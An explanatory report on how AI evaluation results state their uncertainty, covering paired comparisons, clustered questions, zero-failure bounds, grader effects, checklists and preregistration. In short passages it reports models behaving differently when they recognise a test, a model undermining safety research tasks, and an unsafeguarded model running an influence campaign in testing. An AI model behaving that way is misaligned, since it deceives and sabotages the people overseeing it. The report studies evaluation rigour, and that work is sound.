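Most AI evaluation reports state their uncertainty badly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results. The big AI developers now give standard errors or confidence intervals for some of their tests but not for others. Even when they report a standard error, it can be too small if the tester used the wrong formula.

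### Two models and 1,000 questions

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 75% right and model B gets 72%. Someone who knows only these scores has to treat them as separate samples, like the two groups of patients in the earlier trial. The standard errors are 1.37 and 1.42 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.37² + 1.42²), or about 1.97 points. The 95% confidence interval for A's 3-point lead runs from −0.9 to 6.9 points, so B may be the better model.

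Unlike the patients, though, the questions were the same for both models, and the models mostly found the same ones hard. Say both were right on 670 questions and both wrong on 200. On the other 130, A alone was right 80 times and B alone 50 times. Miller, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, recommends working out the difference question by question: 1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average difference is

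√((0.130 − 0.03²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.0114

or 1.14 points, where 0.130 is the share of questions on which the models differed. The interval narrows to between 0.8 and 5.2, so A does seem to be ahead.

That calculation assumes the questions are unrelated. Many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get more than one of them wrong. Suppose the 1,000 questions come in groups of five, and the differences between the models have a correlation of 0.3 within each group. This multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2. The interval widens again and now includes zero.

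| How the tester treats the questions | Standard error of the gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As two separate samples | 1.97 points | −0.9 to 6.9 |
| Paired by question | 1.14 points | 0.8 to 5.2 |
| Paired, in related groups of five | 1.69 points | −0.3 to 6.3 |

Readers who see only "75%" and "72%" can calculate the first row if they know the number of questions. For the other two rows, they need either the results for each question or the tester's own calculation. Miller therefore recommends that reports give the number of questions, the number of groups and the standard error next to each score, and the paired difference between models in a separate table.

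Correcting for groups of related questions can raise the standard error a lot, as Miller found for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which makes the test about as informative as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. It nearly doubled on a set of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, but rose by only about a tenth on another reading test. The Llama 3 technical report, one of the few to include intervals at the time, did not make this correction. Miller thinks that its intervals for reading tests are probably too narrow, and that its intervals for tests with partial credit are too wide because they rely on a formula for right-or-wrong answers.

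Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again, so testers run a benchmark several times and average the scores. Averaging reduces the chance error from the model's inconsistency but not the error from which questions happened to be in the test. In Miller's illustration, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds. A tester who ran those questions five times and counted every answer as independent would report a standard error about a third too small.

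Some testers instead turn down a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make the scores vary more from question to question.

Testers can also calculate in advance whether a benchmark is big enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between A and B, they would need about 1,100 unrelated questions, or about 2,500 if the questions came in related groups of five. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 problems. If models disagreed on those as often as A and B did, testers could reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more.

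### A fixed test or a sample of questions

All these intervals treat the questions as a random sample from a much larger set. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published a paper that treats this assumption more fully. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", how well a model does on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", how well it would do on all similar questions.

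Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different intervals. If models A and B each gave the same answers on every run, A's 3-point lead on these 1,000 questions would be exact and need no interval, but A might be no better on the next 1,000. Two testers could therefore report very different intervals from the same data and both be right, provided they explained which accuracy they meant. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

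Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, an established statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how able each model is. They applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The scores were similar to simple averages, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower. The method needs more assumptions, though testers can check some of them. It can also help find faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

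Developers usually want to claim that a model is better at something broad, such as science, and not just at the questions in the test. But few benchmarks are random samples of a broader set of questions. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used random sampling at least partly, while 12.3% relied entirely on easily available datasets and another 27.0% did so partly. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it performs with larger numbers. A narrow confidence interval around that score applies only to similar questions with easy arithmetic.

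### When a safety test finds nothing

Safety testers often look for rare failures, and the usual formula for the standard error is then unreliable. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 300 trials. The formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1 / 300), or zero, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails. But if the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would still be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester therefore can't rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses.

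If no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate. A tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.01%.

Even then, the trials have to resemble real use. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report issued with the new model, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also told readers to consider the findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 30,000 trials without a failure may show very little about how it behaves in real use.

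Perfect capability scores have the same problem in reverse. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. On a hypothetical 50-task benchmark, a model that succeeded 94% of the time would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

### Errors that more questions don't reduce

Adding questions narrows the interval, but some errors stay the same size. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly, and the grader wrongly rejects one in ten of its right answers and accepts one in twenty of its wrong ones. The measured score will be about 69%, whether there are 1,000 questions or 100,000.

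Grading errors can be much larger than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a benchmark in which another language model grades research reports. The benchmark's creators found that changing the grader could shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking. Anthropic used a different grader because the original was no longer available, and warned readers not to compare its scores with the published ones. Despite an error like this, models scored by the same grader can still be compared with each other, but their scores can't be reliably compared with a fixed safety threshold.

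Question format can also affect how models compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its models o1 and o3 on laboratory problems in virology. Both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct option per question. When the organisation behind the test later asked them to pick every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report stated which format it used, but not that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

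In 2026 Anthropic changed its software for running the same virology test, and the ranking of two models reversed. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic reasonably did not consider the differences meaningful, but a reader who saw only one set of scores could have drawn a firm conclusion about which model knew more virology.

Contamination means that test questions or answers have already reached a model, usually through its training data. It can raise the model's score without making it any better at similar questions. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on mathematics problems from papers posted in June 2026, the month the model's training data end, and acknowledged it could not rule out an overlap. On another benchmark, where the model could search the web, the company blocked sites known to discuss the questions, then used a second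 model to check the transcripts for signs that the first had found the answers anyway.

The hardest problem is construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what people think it measures. In Bean and colleagues' review, 53.4% of papers offered any evidence of it. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards tried to run an online influence campaign, and its score fell within the company's range for a higher level of concern. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the model was trying to persuade simulated people, not real ones. Even a narrow confidence interval around the score would not have shown whether the model could persuade real people.

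Testers can measure some of these errors by running a benchmark with two graders or several prompts and reporting the range of scores. Brodeur and colleagues did something similar when they reanalysed economists' data with other methods.

### Papers and public leaderboards

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published up to 2024, for terms such as "benchmark" and "language model". They used a language model to screen the 2,189 papers they found, and 29 experts read those that remained. Two experts read each paper in a random sample of 46, and their agreement was only moderate, so the 16% is a little uncertain. It also covers only papers that introduced a benchmark. Most of these appeared before Miller's advice of November 2024, so the figure may be better now.

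Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 evaluation results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, to build the display tool described in *Evaluation Cards*. They checked whether each record included the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature and the prompt. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the settings and the developers' contained none.

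The zero may be partly due to how the records reached the database. Outside testers often use software that logs every setting, while someone may have copied a developer's score from an announcement without checking a long report for the settings. But a reader comparing models from public sources would face the same difficulty.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers could seldom compare a developer's score with anyone else's. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Chance would rarely produce gaps that big on a benchmark with 1,000 questions, so many of them must come from differences in how the organisations ran the tests. One organisation's confidence interval would not cover those differences.

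Academic papers that test existing models often leave out what they tested and when. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Of those with full text, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. Many recent models can spend extra time reasoning before they answer, which can greatly improve their results. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models stated whether this feature was on.

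Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the models in these papers lagged behind the best public model at the time, using an index on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was about 10 points, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But they had to estimate most of the test dates, and among the 746 papers that stated the date and had a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. This difference is a reason not to rely heavily on the 10-point figure. The estimated dates may be too late, or more careful researchers may both record the date and use newer models.

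Their other main finding, which doesn't depend on dates, is that an estimated 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3 to 57.9) stated conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A paper could report a correctly calculated interval for an old, cheap model and still mislead a doctor about what current AI can do.

### Three developers' reports in 2025

Unclear results could do the most harm in reports on dangerous capabilities. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, then settled disagreements with the third. They also sent their scores to the companies for comment.

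STREAM asks for a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. All three companies had used a version of the virology test described above, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, which showed how precisely it had measured its score. Google left out how well human experts had done, which the other two companies included, so readers had no way to tell whether its score was worrying.

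Google's report was the least complete of the three. It met at most 5 of the 19 relevant criteria for any single test, even counting those it met only partly. OpenAI's report met up to 11 of 20, and Anthropic's up to 11 of 23. None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or stated what result would have proved their conclusion wrong.

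McCaslin, Righetti and Reed chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other developers were probably doing worse. McCaslin also led the work on STREAM, and some of the scoring required judgement, though checking whether a table contains an interval requires little.

### A system card from 2026

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, includes considerably more about uncertainty, but the coverage is uneven. It gives 95% confidence intervals for the virology test and for an automated audit of the model's behaviour, which averages more than 4,100 investigations per model. The main table of capability scores has no intervals, only averages, usually over five runs, with the best score in each row in bold. Miller had criticised the industry's habit of bolding the best score, because it makes one model look better even when its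 lead could be due to chance.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, the table lists scores of 56% for Fable 5.1 and 52% for Opus 5. A later section of the card lists them as 55.8% and 52.3%, each from 15 runs of every task, with standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points. Treating the scores as separate samples gives an interval of about −1 to 8 points for the gap between the two models.

Even those standard errors may be too small for most readers, who want to know how well a model would do on similar tasks. They are almost exactly the result of treating all 990 runs as independent, but runs of the same task are related because some tasks are harder than others. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a similar test with 70 tasks, Anthropic reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points from nearly as many runs. It explains that models solved most of those tasks either nearly always or hardly ever,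 so the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of tasks. Unless all 66 tasks in the first test are about equally hard, its smaller standard errors probably describe only the uncertainty about accuracy on those particular tasks. For a claim about similar tasks, a standard error near 4 points would be more realistic.

This matters only for close results. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%, a gap far too large to be chance even with the larger standard errors. On the mathematics problems from June 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.7%. Mythos 5.1 ran four times on each of the 49 problems. If GPT-5.6 Sol did too, the lead is nine answers out of 196, which is too small to establish a real difference from the totals alone, though a paired comparison might show one.

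Anthropic interprets its intervals in some places, which the psychologists described earlier rarely did. It describes a small fall in factual accuracy as "within error bars", and calls Mythos 5.1 "statistically tied" with or better than Opus 5 on most measures of apparent wellbeing. It also says that its Terminal-Bench scores for older models match the public leaderboard within the expected noise. Parts of this card are therefore at the third of the four stages.

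### Tests with a handful of people

Judgements about biological risk depend partly on exercises with a small number of experts. Of the chemistry experts who tried to plan a catastrophe with Mythos 5.1's help, two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and another rated it zero. Anthropic plotted each expert's rating as a separate dot. With so few people, this is more informative than an average with an interval, because readers can see how much the experts disagreed.

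In another exercise, seven of nine participants (78%, with an interval from roughly 45% to 94%) said they could not have completed the task without the model. Anthropic ran larger exercises for the next version, released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new system card, in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The interval for 13 of 16 still runs from about 57% to 93%.

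These people were guessing what they could have done without the model, and people may be poor judges of that. This is a bigger problem than the small numbers. A better test would give the model to some teams, chosen at random, and not to others, as in a clinical trial.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews these cards, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but wanted to know what results would have counted as reaching it. Reed and colleagues had found that this information was missing from all three reports from 2025. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a more precise measurement would have changed the decision.

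Anthropic states numerical thresholds for some automated tests. On two long virology tasks, it treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The text gives no interval for either score, and a repeat run could easily have produced 0.79 instead of 0.81. The uncertainty made little difference here because Anthropic already applied the safeguards that go with the lower of its two biological thresholds. When a decision depends on the score, a cautious developer could count a threshold as crossed if the upper end of the score's interval reaches it.

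### Headlines and details

In 2026, the Norwegian research institute Simula published a more critical review, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It compared the card for the previous version with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because these depended on internal software, private grading methods, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. The OpenAI and Google cards had similar problems, and Anthropic gave more information than either company about contamination and how its models compared with competitors'.

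Simula's researchers objected more sharply to how Anthropic presented one finding. The UK's AI safety institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Anthropic included this in its card, but the researchers thought it had placed the finding inconspicuously under a reassuring headline. They saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

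Simula's article gives the ratio without the counts needed to judge its uncertainty. If the newer model had undermined 7 of 300 tasks and the older one 1 of 300, the ratio would be seven, but its interval would run from about 0.9 to 57. If they had undermined 700 and 100 tasks, each out of 30,000, the interval would run from about 5.7 to 8.6. The first result would justify more testing, while the second would be good evidence that the newer model was less safe.

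## What have checklists and preregistration achieved in machine learning so far?

Machine learning conferences now routinely use checklists, but there is little evidence that these have improved papers, and preregistration is still rare. Researchers in the field publish mostly at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do, so conference organisers have the power over reporting that journal editors have in medicine. They have used it to make authors complete checklists, but much less to make them report uncertainty.

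### The first checklists

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, tried a reproducibility checklist on the final versions of its 2018 papers. In 2019 it required one with every submission. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) describe the results in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*.

In 87% of submissions, authors said they had clearly defined the measures they used, but in 36% they said that error bars were not applicable to their results. Some of those papers were purely theoretical. But in 89% of submissions, authors said they had described how they ran their experiments, so at least a quarter of all submissions seem to have contained experiments for which authors considered error bars inapplicable.

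The organisers asked reviewers whether the checklist answers had helped them evaluate the submission, and 34% of the replies were "yes". For many checklist items, the conference accepted a higher share of the papers marked "Yes" than of other papers, but the papers marked "Yes" may just have been better. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that the checklist improved the work.

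Code was easier to check. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those submissions. Almost 75% of the final papers linked to code, up from less than half the year before, although the conference expected code but did not require it. Volunteers, many of them students on university courses, signed up to reproduce 173 of the accepted papers. Their work resembled the American Economic Association's checks, but it began after the papers had been accepted and could not stop one from being published.

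In 2020 the main conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, introduced a similar checklist. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, examined the answers for 10,405 submissions to four of these conferences in 2020 and 2021. They also compared the accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. Eight of the ten comparable items had become more common, including summary statistics such as error bars, the computing resources used, and the settings researchers chose for training.

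This is weak evidence that the checklist caused the change. Other researchers checked the 2018 papers for each item, while authors reported on their own later papers, and authors tend to overstate. At NeurIPS, 38.8% of submissions included code by the authors' account, but only 27.7% did after reviewers had checked. An error that large could make reporting of an item appear to rise when it had not changed. The early sample was also small, and reporting may have been improving anyway. Magnusson and colleagues point out that the 2018 sample contained only experimental papers, to which more of the items applied, which biases the comparison in the other direction.

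After the initial rise, the answers hardly changed from one conference to the next. The largest exception came from different wording of the item on summary statistics, for which the share of "Yes" answers differed by 27 percentage points between two conferences. 8.2% of submissions had the same answer to every item, usually "Yes". The conferences accepted these papers less often than average, so reviewers probably based their decisions on the papers rather than the checklist answers.

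### "No" is an acceptable answer

NeurIPS now rejects without review any paper that lacks the checklist, and it publishes the completed form with the final paper. Authors answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "not applicable". According to the instructions, "Yes" is preferable, but "No" is perfectly acceptable if authors justify it, for example by explaining that error bars would have taken too much computing. *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (November 2026) reprints these rules. The rules make disclosure compulsory but error bars optional, which roughly matches the first of the three levels in the TOP guidelines.

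The advice on error bars is good. Authors should explain which source of variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. But an author can answer "Yes" without doing any of this. Zuo, Delmas and colleagues (2025) answered "Yes" to the question about error bars for *FormCoach*, which tested 11 AI models on giving feedback about people's exercise technique. They explained that they had described their metrics and discussed the results, but their results table has no error bars. They also answered "Yes" to a question about complete mathematical proofs, although the paper has no theorems.

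Error bars would have been useful there. The two models that least often invented a mistake did so for 74.3% and 76.0% of the videos. If both percentages come from all 1,700 pairs of videos in the test, treating them as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the gap of about −1 to 5 percentage points, so either model could be the better one.

### When are error bars too expensive?

Two papers gave different answers to the same question, although both teams said that repeated training would cost too much. In *UGG*, Kiruga, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). In *SpeechDx*, Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for detecting illness from speech and tested 12 existing models on it.

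| | Kiruga and colleagues | Bhalla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper report error bars? | No | Yes |
| Why not repeat the training? | Full training runs of a model this size cost too much | There are 12 models and 27 tasks |
| What they did instead | Reported scores on a range of datasets and tasks | Calculated 95% intervals by resampling the test results |

Training a model usually starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order, so training twice on the same data produces two slightly different models. The only direct way to find out how much their scores differ is to train again, which may be very expensive.

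Sampling error comes from which examples happen to be in the test set. Measuring it requires no training, because the team already has the model's result on every example. Bhalla and colleagues used the bootstrap, in which a computer draws a new test set of the same size from the existing results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. This normally takes seconds or minutes.

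Sampling error can easily be the larger of the two. The benchmark's test set for depression contains 56 people. If a model classified 42 of them correctly, its accuracy would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 86%. The aphasia test set has 237 recordings from only 42 speakers. When people contribute several recordings each, the bootstrap should resample people rather than individual recordings, for the same reason that testers should group related questions.

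Bhalla and colleagues' methods section describes bootstrap intervals only for the 14 tasks with a single test set. For the 13 tasks where they rotated which people they tested on, it describes only an average. Their argument about the amount of computation required is also doubtful. They fitted one small layer on top of each of the 12 models instead of retraining them, and all of that fitting took about 20 hours. Doing it five times would have taken about four days.

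Kiruga and colleagues have a better excuse for not retraining, but they also left out sampling error, which they could have estimated without retraining by resampling their test videos. The NeurIPS instructions encourage this confusion between training variation and sampling error because they list the amount of computing required as a sufficient reason for omitting uncertainty estimates.

Which kind of error matters depends on the claim. A team that says its training method is better needs to know whether the advantage would persist if the training were repeated. An AI evaluation report usually describes one existing model, so variation between training runs is mostly irrelevant, and the cost of repeated training is no reason to leave out a confidence interval. Running a long task many times can be expensive too, but the tester can estimate the sampling error from just one run of each task.

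### Public answers and an automated check

Magnusson and colleagues wanted conferences to publish the completed checklists to make authors more accountable. Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), one of the conferences they had studied, published them for all the papers it accepted in 2025, using a newer checklist that also covers ethics. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the answers for 3,214 papers.

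In the main part of the conference, 44.9% of the explanations for a "No" were ten words or shorter, including 213 blank ones. Word count is a crude test, since "retraining would cost $2 million" is five words long and explains a lot. The contradictory answers are more informative. In 15.5% of these papers, authors said that a whole group of questions did not apply to their work and then answered "Yes" to a question in that group, though the abstract gives a figure of 6%. Some authors probably misread the form. Jinnath and Zhao suggest that the form should disable such questions automatically, which would be easy. They also want a minimum word count, but I expect that would make weak explanations longer without improving them.

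So authors can be careless even when anyone can read their answers, although we don't know whether they were more careless when their answers were private. The experiments section of the checklist had the fewest poor explanations. But a well-completed checklist doesn't guarantee that a paper reports uncertainty, and few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported it.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a stricter use of the form. Authors list every experimental figure and table in the main text and declare how far each can be checked. An AI agent then examines their code and data, within a budget set by the conference, and drafts requests about whatever doesn't match. After approval, the requests go to the authors, who can reply or fix the problem. The student in the *BMJ Open* trial did similar work,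 but it took 87 minutes per paper, which is more human time than a conference with thousands of submissions could provide.

### Preregistering machine learning

Preregistration has made less progress than checklists. NLP researchers rarely discussed it when van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer argued for preregistration and Registered Reports in *Preregistering NLP research* (2021). *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) still called preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

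Machine learning has its own way to limit selective reporting: keeping a test set apart until the end. This fails if researchers look at the test set repeatedly. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a model, all of which would get 75% of similar questions right, and reports the best score on a 1,000-question test. If the versions' chance errors are unrelated, that score will average about 77.6%.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), by Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, proposes preregistration in two phases to prevent such problems. Researchers would register the prediction task and the measure of success at the start. They would register their final model just before they use the test set, because they can't name it until after training.

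Michelle Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* deals with studies that treat language models like participants in a psychology experiment. Such studies often have no test set to protect, and a researcher can change the prompt and rerun the experiment in seconds. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. The versions differed in the model, instructions, questions and treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring and others showed a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have published almost any conclusion.

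Researchers fill in Vaccaro's template with the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings, and the rule for handling refusals. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. They can adapt the design if they write a rule for doing so in advance, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot model gets more than 90% right.

According to Vaccaro, Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a flattering result. I think this is right, but cheap experiments also let sceptical readers try other prompts if they can use the model. Outsiders often can't run a model before its release, so a preregistered plan is more useful then. Vaccaro is more confident about preregistration's record in psychology than the mixed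 evidence supports.

### Repairing a plan midway

A plan for a software experiment can contain bugs. In *Patching the Protocol*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe three of their own preregistered studies, each of which needed one repair. In these studies, a language model proposed rules and a program tested them.

In a study of factory scheduling, the program crashed after 37 pairs of test cases because it could not replace an impossible case in the held-out data. The team fixed the code and kept the 37 pairs after checking that none of them was affected. Readers can rerun that check. In a study of payments to workers, any acceptable scheme had to pay 20 workers at least 3 units each, which made a total of at least 60, but the budget was 50. Every proposal would have failed, and the team might have concluded that language models can't design payment schemes. A trial run exposed the mistake,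 and the team raised the budget to 100 before collecting data. In the third study, the program altered the data each time it scored a proposal, so every proposal got the same score. The program didn't crash, and without a trial run the team could have published the results.

Chen and colleagues report that no repair changed a success criterion, a threshold or the scoring rule, but this depends on their own definitions. In the payment study, they changed how simulated workers respond to bad offers, which affects the outcome even if the formula for it stays the same. The three cases show that a useful plan needs a dated log of changes, though they all come from one team and can't show how common such repairs are.

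### What a safety tester could fix in advance

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model gives harmful help. The plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Add safeguards unless the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is below 1% | Moving the line after a bad result |
| Sample size | 500 trials | Running too few trials to find a problem |
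| Scoring | A named grading model with a fixed prompt | Choosing the most flattering grader |
| Stopping rule | One full run, repeated only if the software fails | Testing again until the model passes |

Under this plan, the model passes if it fails at most once in 500 trials. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2% would still have about a one-in-four chance of not passing, so a developer who wants to avoid false alarms has a reason to run more trials. The stopping rule matters most near a threshold. If a model is equally likely to score above or below it, three attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one score on the side the developer prefers.

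*Safety Under Scaffolding* shows that planning an analysis in advance is feasible. It compared models' safety with and without scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools or work in steps, and found that the choice of scoring method can create or reverse an apparent effect. The plan stated in advance that a difference of less than 2 percentage points either way would count as equivalent. Claiming equivalence requires a confidence interval for the difference that fits inside those limits, which is much harder to achieve than a finding of "no significant difference". With a failure rate of 10% and no real difference, a tester would need about 3,900 independent trials in each condition for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

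*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) would set an even higher standard for studies of whether AI helps people do harm. It recommends that such studies have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect. If 40% of people could complete a dangerous task unaided and a rise to 60% would be worrying, a study would need about 156 people in each group. The exercises in Anthropic's latest system card had 16 participants per scenario.

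*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the full version of the checklist for tests of chemical and biological risks, gives full credit only if developers say what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered that in advance. Reuel and colleagues instead ask whether the people who built a test registered its design before building it.

Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered their audit of academic AI evaluations and list where they departed from the plan. But they say only that they dated the plan before posting the paper, which is a weaker assurance than dating it before they saw the data.

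### What is hard to fix in advance

The hardest part to plan is elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. Testers try prompts, add tools and sometimes train the model further, using the results of each attempt to choose the next. A rule that allowed only one prompt would make a dangerous model look safe, because it would miss abilities that a determined criminal could find by trying many. Testers can still fix the amount of effort in advance, work on practice tasks, and then run the best version once on tasks they have held back. This applies the two-phase idea again, and fixing the effort also prevents a developer from stopping early because the scores are reassuringly low.

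Short release cycles are a weaker excuse for not writing a plan in advance. Anthropic released a new version of its main model about two months after publishing the previous system card, which leaves little time to write a separate plan for each release, but developers reuse many of their tests, so they could write one plan and log the changes. New risks are harder to plan for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's safety policy in which the company declines to set thresholds for some capabilities and promises ongoing assessment instead. That is reasonable while nobody knows what score would indicate danger, though the developer should be able to name a threshold before the final test.

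A public plan could also reveal a dangerous method or an unreleased model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore accepts a plan that the developer has shared with a credible third party. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that government AI institutes in the United States and Britain store such plans securely and have independent experts review them before testing begins. A developer could also keep the plan secret and publish a digital fingerprint of it, which would later prove that the text had not changed. But the developer could publish fingerprints of several plans and reveal only the one that suited its results, so someone would have to track how many it had published.

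Conferences can't require any of this of system cards, because developers publish them without submitting them for review. But conferences do review many of the papers that introduce benchmarks, and could ask that each benchmark's questions come with code for calculating an interval.

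## Can software, independent evaluators and funders raise the standard without a law?

Software, independent evaluators and funders can probably raise the standard somewhat without a law. The software that runs AI tests already calculates standard errors, so reporting them takes a developer almost no effort, and outside evaluators can embarrass a company that makes weak claims. But none of them can do what medical editors did when they refused to publish unregistered trials. AI developers publish system cards on their own websites, so nobody can reject one for lacking confidence intervals.

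### What the software calculates

Two free and widely used programs for testing language models are Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the LM Evaluation Harness, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. Both normally report standard errors automatically. Most of Inspect's built-in scoring methods report the standard error next to the accuracy, according to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*. In the harness, testers have to set an option to zero to turn standard errors off, according to EleutherAI's documentation. The harness also saves the model's answer to every question by default, so testers can later compare two models question by question.

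Inspect also handles repeated runs sensibly. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, it averages the runs of each question and then works from those averages, which avoids the mistake of counting every run as an independent answer.

Some of the other defaults are less helpful. Inspect corrects for related questions only if the tester specifies which questions belong together. Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test, so a tester who kept the default there would report the smaller, uncorrected figure. The default also gives a standard error of zero when a model never fails. Inspect has a better method for this case, the Wilson interval, but the tester has to choose it. After 300 trials without a failure, that interval would put the failure rate between 0 and about 1.3%. The documentation also suggests comparing two models by checking whether their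 intervals overlap, which is a poor method, and none of the built-in measures it lists gives the paired difference.

The person who writes a test for Inspect can fix most of this, because the test's code can specify which measures to calculate. If they group a reading benchmark's questions by passage, everyone who runs that version gets the corrected standard error without having to know why it matters. This would reach many more people than advice to individual testers.

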